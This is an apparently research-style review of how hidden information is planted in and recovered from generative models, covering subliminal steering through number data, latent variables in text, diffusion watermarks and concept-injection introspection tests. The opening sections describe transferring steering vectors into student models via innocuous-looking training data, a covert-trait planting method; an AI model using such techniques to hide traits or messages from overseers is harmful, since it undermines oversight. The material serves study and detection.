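An experimenter can plant a direction in a language model by training it on text from a steered teacher, a model that has the direction added to its residual stream while it writes. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used steered teachers to generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned students on those sequences, starting each student from the same weights as its teacher. The students' hidden states shifted towards the steering vector, most strongly around the layers where the teacher had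 been steered. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's residual stream instead of adding it generally reversed the shift. Because teacher and student start from the same weights, they share a coordinate system, so the student's shift can be compared with the steering vector without an alignment map.

Morgulis and Hewitt also recovered the vector from the data alone. They froze the original model and trained a single added vector so that the model would predict the numbers. The trained vector had a high cosine similarity with the original steering vector, while the same procedure on numbers from an unsteered teacher gave a cosine similarity near zero.

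These vectors encoded particular phrases or preferences, which a model might already represent. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that students also learn random steering vectors, so a vector doesn't need prior meaning to be learned. In their controls, students trained on neutral data already had a cosine of about 0.1 with teacher vectors derived from prompts such as "You love cats", whereas random directions in models of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Using the value for random directions as the baseline would therefore have made ordinary fine-tuning look like a planted signal.

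Whether a direction transfers depends partly on the training procedure. Blank and colleagues could not produce transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, an optimiser that uses the same step size for every weight. Morgulis and Hewitt produced it with the same optimiser after searching for suitable settings. A failed transfer may therefore be due to the optimiser, in which case it is not evidence about the geometry of the student's representations.

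### A hidden variable in ordinary text

The planted information can also be a pattern of change over time. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences produced by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. An ideal reader of the sequence keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. The researchers found that the residual stream encodes this belief state linearly.

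Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, extended the test to English text. Gemma 2 2B generated the text while steered at every token along one of eight sparse-autoencoder directions, one for each state of the latent variable. Jerpelea chose directions that were nearly orthogonal and did not tend to be active together. The eight states formed a ring. At each token the active state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and moved to each neighbour with probability 0.025, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea drew each document's sequence of states before generating the text, and trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each.

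This design has a known best decoder. Jerpelea rebuilt the writer's memory of earlier tokens without steering at each step, so the next token depended only on the visible text and the current state. The exact probability of state j after token xₜ is therefore

bₜ(j) ∝ Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ P(xₜ | earlier text, state j),

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Suppose the reader is certain of state 3, and the next token is five times as likely under state 4 as under any other. The probability of state 4 becomes 0.11. If the token had favoured state 7 instead, the probability of state 7 would have remained zero, because the chain cannot get there in one step.

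Even this optimal observer identified the current state 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Telling eight equally likely states apart takes 2.1 nats of evidence, but each token supplies about 0.05 to 0.1 nats, or 1 to 2 nats over an average stay in one state. No decoder of the student's activations could do better than the observer, since the student receives only the text.

A linear probe on the student's best layer explained 49% of the variance in the correct probabilities and identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, so the student partially tracks these probabilities. The shortfall from 76.2% may come from the student's imperfect learning or from the probe being linear, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

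Little of this depends on the ring, as a control student shows. It trained on text with the same eight directions and the same average stay in each state, but with jumps to any other state equally likely. On the ring documents, its probe explained 41% of the variance and was right 52% of the time. The main student's probe explained 8 percentage points more of the variance, which is the evidence that the main student had learned which transitions were possible. The two students performed alike in the part of each document before the first switch, where that knowledge should matter least.

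### Is there a ring inside the student?

The optimal observer's probabilities fill a ring-shaped region when projected onto two dimensions, and the probe's estimates form a noisier version of that ring. This similarity is weak evidence about the student, because Jerpelea trained the probe to reproduce those probabilities. The estimates of any moderately accurate probe would tend to form a similar shape.

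Jerpelea therefore also averaged the student's activations over all tokens written in each state. The eight averages, or centroids, fell in the correct ring order along their top two principal components. But memory of recent text alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the student represents the states by eight perpendicular directions, and its activations are on average 80% the current state's direction and 20% the previous state's. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, each centroid is 0.8 of its own direction plus 0.1 of each neighbour's. Neighbouring centroids then have a cosine of 0.24, and those two steps apart have a cosine of 0.015, so the centroids form a ring even though the underlying directions have no ring structure.

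To remove this effect, Jerpelea recomputed the centroids using only tokens before the first switch. The ring vanished from the top two components. A search for a plane in which the centroids followed a circle in the right order found one that explained 38% of their variance at layer 11. The average over all 2,520 possible ring orders must be 2/7, or 29%, because a circle uses two of the seven dimensions that eight centred points can span. The true order explained more variance than any other. It ranked in the middle for the control with random jumps and for another control trained on unsteered text. The ring is therefore a modest part of the arrangement, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the random-jump control links it to the order of the transitions.

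The ring could also reflect the student's expectations about switching rather than an arrangement of the states themselves. An observer reading the tokens does not know that no switch has happened yet. If the observer was certain of state 3 and then received no evidence for ten tokens, they should assign 64% to state 3, 16% to each neighbour and 2% to each state two steps away. If the student encodes such probabilities along eight perpendicular directions, its centroids before the first switch will still form a ring. Repeating the analysis on tokens where the optimal observer is almost certain of the state would help to decide between these explanations. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the ring, so it is unknown whether the student's predictions depend on it.

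### Surviving directions and learned arrangements

Sablayrolles and colleagues planted vectors that are defined only in the space of the network used to mark the data, so their decoder needs a map between that space and a new network's. Jerpelea planted an order that shows in the distances between centroids, so the decoder can detect a ring without knowing which directions the student uses. Because this decoder does not search for Gemma's eight steering directions in the student, it cannot show whether they survived.

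Radioactive data has an exact null distribution because its carriers are drawn at random, and with 1,000 classes it can give very strong evidence that the new network responds to the planted directions. The ring test's p-value for a single student cannot fall below 1 in 2,520, but it tests for relations that the student had to build during training, since Jerpelea chose directions that did not themselves form a ring.

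A recovery rate can also reflect such relations poorly. Probe accuracy for the two students trained on steered text differed by only about six points, yet only one student had a detectable ring. Jerpelea proposes a harder test that uses states, such as colours, that already resemble one another to different degrees, and a chain that links them in an unrelated order. The arrangement of the student's centroids would then show whether meaning or the planted transitions had more influence.

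## Bits planted in an image generator's latent input

Image generators start from random numbers, which makes them convenient for planted-information tests. An experimenter can write a message into those numbers, run the generator with its weights unchanged and try to read the message from the picture.

Most such tests use diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. During training, the model receives pictures with noise added and learns to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space. In version 2.1, the starting noise is 16,384 independent Gaussian numbers, arranged as four 64 × 64 grids. Typically, about 50 denoising steps, steered by a text prompt, turn this noise into a latent code of the same size, which an image decoder expands into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. Researchers usually plant the bits in the starting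 noise and read them from the finished picture.

### Rings and signs

In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) plant a key in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. The transform describes the noise as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and they replace the low-frequency values inside a small circle with a key that is constant along each ring. To test a picture, they estimate its starting noise and measure how far the values in the circle are from the key. In an unmarked picture these values are approximately Gaussian, so the squared distance follows a known distribution and gives a p-value. The test only detects whether a picture is marked, so it gives little information about individual directions.

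*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) writes many bits at once. It draws the size of each starting number from a Gaussian as usual and lets the message determine the sign. A cipher scrambles the message first, so the signs look random and the marked noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. Unlike an added vector, these signs therefore cannot push the state outside its ordinary range. In the standard setting, each of 256 bits controls 64 signs, and the message decoder recovers each bit by a majority vote over its signs.

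### Running the generator backwards

To read the signs, the message decoder has to estimate the starting noise from the picture. Many samplers, the procedures that carry out the denoising, are deterministic. In the one called DDIM, each step has the form

z_{t−1} = a_t z_t + b_t ε(z_t, t),

where z_t is the state with t steps still to go, ε is the network's noise prediction, and a_t and b_t are fixed numbers. Solving for the earlier state gives

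z_t = (z_{t−1} − b_t ε(z_t, t)) / a_t.

The right-hand side contains the unknown z_t, so DDIM inversion uses ε(z_{t−1}, t) instead, assuming that the prediction hardly changes from one step to the next. To get from the picture back to a latent code, it uses the autoencoder's image encoder.

The prompt is another source of error. Generators usually compute one prediction with the prompt and one without, then multiply the difference between them, often by 7.5, in a step called guidance. People share pictures without their prompts, so the inversion normally uses an empty prompt and no guidance, which means it reverses a somewhat different process from the one that made the picture. Wen and colleagues found that stronger guidance increases the inversion error.

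If a bit is recovered incorrectly, the generator may have discarded it or the inversion may have misread it. The standard recovery rate is too high to help distinguish these causes. Yang, Zeng and colleagues recovered 99.99% of bits from unaltered pictures, but the vote among copies of each bit hides most of the errors in individual signs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *OSI*, tested the same system with fewer copies and recovered 99.84% of bits with 16 copies, 94.08% with four and 85.60% with one.

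If each sign failed independently 14.4% of the time, voting would recover 94.4% of bits with four copies and 99.95% with 16. The measured error rate with 16 copies is about three times the predicted 0.05%, so the failures probably cluster in certain pictures or regions. With 64 copies, even a mediocre message decoder scores close to 100%, so tests that compare decoders should use one copy.

### The same pictures with different message decoders

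Chen and colleagues replaced the inversion with a network trained to predict the signs in a single pass. They initialised it with the generator's weights and trained it on pictures whose starting noise they knew. The table shows results for unaltered Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures generated from new prompts, with one copy of each bit.

| Message decoder | Signs correct |
|---|---|
| Generator's own network, one step, no further training | 72.4% |
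| DDIM inversion, 50 steps | 85.6% |
| Inversion matched to the generator's sampler | 86.6% |
| Trained one-step network | 88.1% |
| Trained one-step network with retrained image encoder | 88.7% |

The generation settings were the same in every row, so the 16-point range comes from the message decoders. By the data-processing inequality, the pictures contain at least as much information about the signs as the best decoder recovers. Its accuracy of 88.7% corresponds to at least 0.49 bits per sign, or about 8,000 bits per picture, compared with 0.41 bits per sign for DDIM inversion. Chen and colleagues report that their method doubles the capacity, but only for altered pictures. The other 11% of signs may be lost, or a better decoder might read some of them.

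On SDXL, a larger generator, the range was wider. The trained network recovered 82.8% of signs, DDIM inversion 78.5%, and the inversion matched to the sampler only 66.1%. Using only the matched inversion, which sounds like the most faithful choice, would have greatly overestimated how much information the generator lost. An even more misleading failure occurred when Chen and colleagues started the one-step network from random weights. Training did not converge, although the pictures still contained the bits that the pretrained version could recover.

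### Why signs are fragile

Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeMark*, point out that many of the numbers in Gaussian noise lie close to zero, where a small error is enough to flip the sign. The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that the inversion returns each number plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The share of wrong signs is then

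arctan(σ) / π.

An error rate of 14.4% corresponds to σ = 0.49, where the recovered noise still has a 0.90 correlation with the original. A number of size 0.1 is recovered with the wrong sign 42% of the time, and a number of size 2 about twice in 100,000. A number's size sets how strongly its bit is planted, so the sign accuracy is an average over bits of very different strengths.

Changing the encoder can therefore raise the recovery rate without any change in the generator. T2SMark, a variant of Gaussian Shading, encodes its bits in numbers far from zero. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 4,096-bit messages and multi-step inversion, it recovered 99.1% of bits, compared with 94.1% for ordinary Gaussian Shading. Qian and colleagues sort the starting numbers into groups by size and encode the message in the arrangement of the groups instead of in signs, so reading it depends on many numbers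 together.

But real inversion errors are not independent. *FARI* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports partial outlines of the picture in the difference between the recovered and the true noise. The errors therefore depend on the picture's content, so a few simple pictures would not give a reliable estimate of them.

### Testing with a more exact inversion

Applying a more exact inversion to the same pictures can help separate the two errors. If it recovers more bits, those bits were in the pictures and the first inversion misread them. If the recovery rate stays the same, the missing bits may be lost, or both inversions may share a fault.

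Inversion methods have to be compared on the same pictures. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) notes that several exact inversion methods modify the sampler, so they cannot invert pictures from common samplers. Testing one of these methods against DDIM inversion therefore changes both the generator and the message decoder. ExactDPM, a method by Hong and colleagues, instead uses optimisation to invert pictures from an ordinary sampler.

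Yang, Fang and colleagues compared these approaches using messages with 64 copies of each bit. On unaltered pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM inversion and ExactDPM both recovered 100% of bits, so no method could improve on them. On altered pictures, DDIM inversion recovered 97.6% and ExactDPM 96.7%. A one-step network they had trained on altered pictures recovered 98.2%, even though its estimates of the starting noise were less precise than DDIM's on clean pictures. A method's precision in recovering the noise is therefore not the same as its success in reading the message.

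A more exact inversion method can do worse. Exactly inverting the unguided process is still the wrong inversion for a picture made with guidance, and if the picture has been altered, the method accurately follows a path the generator never took. Yang, Fang and colleagues suggest that ExactDPM drifts in the wrong direction on cropped pictures because it tries to fill in the missing parts.

Chen and colleagues' results at different guidance scales also bear on the mismatch. As guidance rose from 1 to 10, the accuracy of DDIM inversion fell from 92.6% to 83.1%. The accuracy of their trained network fell from 93.6% to 86.0%, so most of the decline remains even with a decoder that does not retrace the generator's steps. Strong guidance may make the generator discard more of the starting noise. But the network was trained only on pictures made at a scale of 7.5, so some of its decline may come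 from that limited training.

A cleaner test would plant one copy of each bit, use unaltered pictures from an ordinary sampler, and give each inversion the true prompt and guidance scale. An experimenter who generated the pictures has this information, unlike a company tracing pictures found online.

### Reading before the image decoder

The experimenter can also start the inversion from the original latent code instead of the finished picture, which skips the image decoder and encoder. Comparing recovery from the two starting points shows the joint effect of the decoder and encoder. According to *TraceMark-LDM* (2025), decoding a latent code into a picture and encoding it again produces a noticeably different code, and this difference can grow during the inversion.

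The joint effect still combines information loss with encoder error, because the picture may determine the latent code even if the image encoder gets it wrong. Instead of using the encoder, one can search for the latent code whose decoded picture best matches the observed one. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) reports that this significantly reduces the recovery error, which suggests that the picture contained some of the missing detail but the encoder failed to extract it.

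A failed search is much weaker evidence. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on tabular data generators, notes that the search is not guaranteed to find the true code. On tables, the search was unstable and sometimes produced invalid numbers. *MUSE* also measures the error after each stage of the inversion. For images, the same procedure would show how much error the encoder introduces before the first inversion step.

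### The Gaussian theorem

None of these tests establishes the most that any decoder could recover. Jeon and colleagues proved in September 2026 what that limit is for a Gaussian generator. In the linear version, the output is

X = AS + BU + Z,

where S is the context, such as a prompt, U is the latent input that carries the message, and Z is Gaussian noise added by the generator. A and B are fixed matrices. If U is independent of S, the argument has four steps:

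1. Subtract the output that the context alone would predict. What remains is T + Z, where T = BU is the visible effect of the latent.
2. Two latents with the same T give exactly the same distribution of outputs in a given context, so no decoder can tell them apart.
3. Take any scheme that encodes messages by choosing T. The encoder can turn it into a scheme for the real generator by picking, at random, a latent U with BU = T.
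4. The outputs and the decoding errors are then the same as before. Replacing U by T therefore loses nothing, and only T can carry a message.

The random choice in step 3 matters because Jeon and colleagues require that marked outputs have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. The encoder can fill in the invisible part of U without using up any of the secret key it shares with the decoder.

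After rescaling the noise to have the same size in every direction, T splits into independent components with signal-to-noise ratios γ₁, γ₂, and so on. With unlimited key, the capacity per output is

½ log₂(1 + γ₁) + ½ log₂(1 + γ₂) + …

If the latent numbers have variance 1, the non-zero γ's are eigenvalues of the pullback metric. A generator with gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and unit noise has signal-to-noise ratios of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0, so it can carry 1.16 + 0.50 + 0.16 + 0 = 1.82 bits. Capacity also depends on how the total signal-to-noise ratio is divided among the components. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, four components with ratios of 2 each carry 3.17 bits, while four with ratios of 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 carry 2.11 bits, although both sets total 8.

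Sign accuracies can mislead in the same way as the overlapping directions in the linear model. If a generator passes on only the sum of two latent numbers, with negligible noise, and a random bit is written into the sign of each number, the best decoder recovers each bit with 75% accuracy. If the encoder instead wrote a single bit into the sign of the sum, the decoder would recover it almost every time.

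In this model, the generator's loss consists of the uncertainty about the part of U that does not affect T and the uncertainty about T that Z makes unavoidable. Any further error in estimating T comes from the decoder. Comparing the whole recovered latent with the original would therefore attribute some of the generator's loss to the inversion.

The proof requires S, U and X to be jointly Gaussian and the generator's noise to have some variance in every direction of the output. The capacity formula applies to long series of outputs, each of which the generator processes independently. Stable Diffusion with a deterministic sampler does not meet these conditions, because its response is nonlinear and it adds no noise after the starting point. For such a generator, the theorem can guide test design, but its formula does not give the number of recoverable bits.

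Jeon and colleagues also show that telling the decoder the context does not increase the capacity. The prompt could still help in reading Gaussian Shading, because the encoder in their scheme adapts its choice of latent to the context in advance, whereas Gaussian Shading writes the same signs whatever the prompt.

### How changes to a picture reach the recovered noise

A deterministic generator adds no noise, but compression or other changes to the picture may add some afterwards. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) uses Lipschitz constants to analyse how such changes affect the recovered latent noise. A map has Lipschitz constant L if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L.

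Let w be the planted pattern and ŵ the pattern recovered from an altered picture. For sufficiently small alterations, they prove that

|w − ŵ| ≤ L_inv (1 + L_alt) L_gen r,

where the three constants belong to the inversion, the alteration and the generation. The quantity r allows for the error already present in an unaltered picture, from numerical approximation, mismatched guidance and the clipping of values. Detection succeeds if the distance stays below a threshold R. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers R, and if R falls below r, even unaltered pictures can fail the test.

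The experiments with Tree-Ring patterns show both kinds of error. The distances between the planted and recovered patterns were above zero even for unaltered pictures. They fell slightly when the inversion used more steps, so part of that baseline is numerical error. Stronger alterations increased the distances. Rotating a picture by five degrees also increased them, although a ring looks the same after any rotation, so the pattern's symmetry is not fully preserved in the recovered noise.

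Yeh and colleagues conclude that any change to a picture must grow significantly during inversion because the generation and inversion constants both exceed 1. The theorem does not support this, since a Lipschitz constant limits how much a change can grow but does not require it to grow. For example, if a generator scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, generation and inversion both have a Lipschitz constant of 2, yet running one after the other returns the starting point exactly. A disturbance of 0.1 in the output shrinks to 0.05 in the recovered noise along the first direction and grows to 0.2 along the second.

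Inversion thus shrinks some disturbances and amplifies others, with the most amplification along directions where the generator's gain is low. These directions also have the lowest capacity in the Gaussian theorem. Measuring recovery separately along high-gain and low-gain directions would test this in a real generator, whereas a single distance for the whole pattern averages over them.

The analysis also assumes an ideal denoiser and an exactly invertible sampler, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in practice. In their notation, re-encoding recovers the latent code exactly, but *TraceMark-LDM* found that it does not.

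### What an image decoder learns to reproduce

An experimenter can also write a message into the latent code after denoising. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (January 2026), Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues jointly trained an embedder, which adds a small, message-dependent change to the latent code, and an extractor, which reads 64 bits from the resulting picture. For comparison, they trained a second pair whose embedder changes the pixels instead.

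They then tested whether an image decoder could learn to produce the marks by itself. They chose one fixed message, made marked pictures with an embedder, and fine-tuned the image decoder to output the marked picture when given the unmarked latent code. The loss was

difference from the marked picture + λ × extractor's error on the message.

With λ = 0, the image decoder can learn the mark only by copying its appearance. The table gives the share of bits the extractor read correctly, averaged over a range of alterations to the pictures. Chance is 50%. DCAE is a diffusion model, and RAR-XL generates a picture as a sequence of discrete codes.

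| Source of the mark | DCAE, latent mark | DCAE, pixel mark | RAR-XL, latent mark | RAR-XL, pixel mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedder | 95.18% | 97.78% | 93.96% | 97.27% |
| Image decoder, λ = 0 | 94.41% | 51.38% | 81.40% | 50.15% |
| Image decoder, λ = 0.1 | 96.77% | 89.16% | 90.57% | 50.81% |
| Image decoder, λ = 1 | not reported | 92.95% | not reported | 71.25% |

With λ = 0, DCAE's image decoder learned the latent mark almost completely and the pixel mark hardly at all. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that pixel marks consist of fine, high-frequency detail that a decoder with limited capacity has difficulty producing, while latent marks have a more regular structure. Latent marks should also be easier to learn because the original decoder already produces the marked picture when given the marked code, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to make the corresponding shift internally.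 A picture with a pixel mark, however, may be one that the decoder cannot produce from any code.

But the marks also differed in strength. In DCAE, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 31.06 dB for pictures with the latent mark and 43.48 dB for those with the pixel mark, so the latent mark's mean squared change was about 17 times larger. Under a loss that measures differences between pictures, ignoring the latent mark would have increased the image decoder's loss far more than ignoring the pixel mark. A comparison at equal strength would show how much of the gap is due to the type of mark.

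The two image decoders also seem to have missed the pixel mark in different ways. RAR-XL's fine-tuned decoder changed the original pictures only a quarter as much as the mark did, measured by mean squared change, so it had evidently learned to leave the mark out. DCAE's decoder changed the pictures about four times as much as the mark did, yet conveyed almost none of the message. Its own reconstruction errors may have obscured the mark.

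When λ is above zero, training rewards any change that makes the extractor output the right bits, so the image decoder no longer has to imitate a particular mark. In DCAE, the image decoder trained on the latent mark with λ = 0.1 scored higher than the original embedder, so it must have learned something other than an exact copy. As with photographs that an optimiser adjusts for a fixed network, a high score then shows only that the image decoder can produce patterns the extractor recognises.

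With the extractor in the loss, DCAE's image decoder produced pictures from which the same extractor read 92.95% of the pixel mark's bits. The decoder can therefore output readable marks, so the 51.38% at λ = 0 reflects a failure to learn the mark by copying. Picture quality was worse with the extractor in the loss, as the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) rose from 10.84 for the original pixel marks to 17.08.

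A fixed extractor may also miss a mark that the image decoder learned in an altered form. A better test would fine-tune many image decoders with different random messages at λ = 0, train a new extractor on the pictures from some of them, and measure recovery on the rest. A single decoder would not be enough, because all its pictures carry the same message and the new extractor could memorise it.

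## Vectors added inside a language model, read by a probe and by the model itself

A language model can be used to decode its own activations. An experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream, ask the model what changed, and compare its answer with a probe's reading of the same state. Rubin and colleagues made this comparison in November 2026 with their nine-sentence test on OLMo 3 32B.

### One altered sentence among nine

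The prompt lists nine short sentences, warns that someone may have altered some of them inside the model without changing their words, and asks which. While the model reads sentence k, the experimenters change its residual stream at one layer:

h_t ← h_t + α r v, for every token t of sentence k.

The vector v has length 1, r is the typical length of the stream's vectors at that layer, and α is the strength. Half the vectors come from concept words such as "Lighthouses" and half are random. The model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest probability of coming next. The table gives results at α = 4, with the probe reading the last token at layer 24 as before. Chance is 11.1%.

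| Network | Planting site | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | Layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | Layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | Layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

At step 0, before any training, the probe scored 37.2% with planting at layer 0, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

In the first row, the probe could easily read the location at the token where the model had to answer, but the model's remaining layers did not turn it into the right digit. The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labelled trials, while the model had only the question, which it probably could not follow so early in its training. Each passage appears nine times, each time with a different sentence altered, so a model that always gave the same digit would also score exactly 11.1%. The model's score may therefore result from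 always giving the same digit.

Moving the planting site from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the probe's score by 16 points and the model's by 52. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 and strength 4 because the released model performed best with those settings, so 89.6% is its best case. A researcher who tested only layer 6 could have concluded that the model has little access to the altered location, even though the result depends heavily on where the vector is added.

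### A position as the message

The message in this test is a position, so recovery shows that information travels from the altered tokens to the last one. When Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the change at the later reading sites vanished, which confirms that attention carries the information.

Recovery is much weaker evidence about which directions reach the last token's state. If the later layers responded linearly to the planted vector, v and −v would move that state to opposite sides of its undisturbed position. A linear probe assigns each answer a convex region, so it could give both states the same answer only if it also gave that answer to the undisturbed state between them. Only one of the nine answers can belong to the undisturbed state. For the other eight sentences, the probe could be right for at most half of the random vectors,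 since each vector is as likely as its opposite. Its accuracy could not exceed 5/9, or 56%.

The probe scored 80.2% on random vectors planted at layer 6, so it must rely partly on a response that v and −v both produce, which no Jacobian describes.

One candidate is normalisation, the rescaling of vectors to a standard length at several points in a transformer. If the planted vector is perpendicular to a token's original vector and four times as long, their sum has a cosine of only 0.24 with the original, whichever way the planted vector points. Even if later layers erased the planted direction entirely, the last token might therefore receive less than usual from the altered sentence, and a probe could use that difference to identify the sentence.

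A change in attention can also directly reveal where a vector was planted, without passing on the vector itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the sentence test, planted concept vectors in one of five sentences at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 3, the last token's attention increased most to the sentence containing the vector. This happened on every trial in all 32 attention heads, the parallel units that copy information between tokens.

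### Random networks without a question

The 37.2% at step 0 came from a prompt that asked about altered sentences. Rubin and colleagues removed the question and the instructions to test whether the question mattered. They planted new random directions at layer 6 of three networks with random weights, and trained probes to read layer 24 at line breaks after the list. They also ran the test on the pretrained model. The training and test sentences came from separate pools.

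| Strength | Random weights, just after the list | Random weights, 256 tokens later | Pretrained, just after the list | Pretrained, 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% | 50.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% | 53.0% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% | 48.1% | 14.3% |

The random networks passed the location on without any training, so recovering a strong planted position from a language model is not evidence that the model has learned to monitor its internal states. Training does improve recovery at lower strengths. In the prompted test with a strength of 1 at layer 0, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. At some strengths, however, an early checkpoint gave better recovery than a much later one.

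In the top row of the pretrained columns, at strength 0, the experimenters planted nothing, yet the probes were right in 77 and 76 of 540 trials, where chance predicts 60. Shuffling the test labels gave scores this high less than 2% of the time. The experimenters had balanced and shuffled the target positions before choosing the sentences, and they could not find a leak. Both scores come from the same passages, so the second adds little evidence to the first, and both could still be high by chance.

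Just after the list, the pretrained network's scores are far above this control, so the planted vector clearly left a trace there. At a distance of 256 tokens, they match the control and fall below those of the random networks. Training may stop the location from spreading to tokens where it isn't needed, since an artefact that adds three points would not obviously hide a real signal. This explanation is not certain, because the artefact's unexplained cause may have other effects, and strengths scaled to each network's typical vector length may not disturb the networks equally.

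The probes were also sensitive to the text's format. In the random networks at strength 8, probes with frozen weights scored 20.6–28.9% on new numbered text but only 11.1–12.2% after the experimenters deleted the sentence numbers. Deleting the numbers also shortens the text and moves every token, so the drop doesn't show that the location information was gone.

### Concept injection

When the information to recover is which vector was planted, recovery depends more directly on how the model processes different directions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a test of this kind, called concept injection. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey records the activations that follow "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. He then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and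 asks whether it detects one and what it is about. He adds the vector while the model reads and answers this question.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one.

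Naming the concept is limited evidence of introspection, because a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, even if the model notices nothing about its own state. Lindsey therefore requires the model to say it detects something before it names the concept, since the vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes". He counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends causally on the internal state, does not rely on reading earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of the state itself. He regards his evidence for the last condition as indirect.

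*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) offers some evidence that naming a planted concept can involve more than this steering. With the same vectors planted, Gemma 3 27B named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3% when given a prompt that measured steering alone. Among the models that followed the steering prompt, only Gemma showed this advantage.

### Detection without identification

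Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated concept injection with 821 concepts in two large open models. In Qwen3-235B, the share of coherent answers that reported an injection peaked at 53.9% across layers, and the share that named the right concept peaked at 13.9%. In Llama 3.1 405B, the highest figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but Qwen had only 30 of these, so a false-positive rate of almost 10% could have gone undetected.

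The wrong names mostly reflect a tendency to guess the same word. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was not among the 821 concepts. When asked to name a word with no vector planted, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%.

Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what, and that the planted vector later steers some answers towards the right word. The timing of the guesses supports this inference. When the experimenters planted the vector at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after about 43. When they stopped adding the vector before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the models mentioned the right concept much less often.

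A habitual guess doesn't show that the content is missing, because a decoder with a strong default guess will give it whenever the evidence is weak. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a test that was more likely to reveal the content. They added a vector for one of nine concepts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list in random order. A vector for "love" does not favour any particular digit, so steering alone cannot produce the right answer.

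They read the answers at layer 62 of 64 with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state. The table shows the average probability of choosing five of the concepts when the prompt explained how a transformer can reach its earlier states.

| Concept | Chosen when planted | Chosen on average over all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
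| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model chooses "programming" almost every time it is planted, but also chooses it when many other concepts are planted. "Love" has a much lower recovery rate, yet planting it makes the model eight times as likely to choose it. A single concept's recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which the model chooses that concept when it isn't planted.

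The average accuracy over all nine concepts is 30%. If the errors were spread evenly, the answers would carry 0.18 bits of information about the planted concept. They carried 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17, because the errors also depend on which concept was planted. A decoder trained on the model's answers could therefore use the errors too. Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of a planted vector persist, not that the model recognises them as such. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Persistence is what matters for a question about geometry, and some differences between carrier directions clearly persisted here.

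### Readiness to answer yes

A planted vector may also make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. When they planted a vector at layer 0, detection appeared to be 97.3% accurate after they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no". But the vector raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a later study of the same model, also attributes the model's apparent detection to this general shift toward "yes".

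The same model could still locate the altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy. A preference for "yes" cannot improve this score, and neither can a preference for one number, because the experimenters moved the vector through all ten positions. Information about the vector therefore reached the model's answer, so the yes-or-no test failed because of its question.
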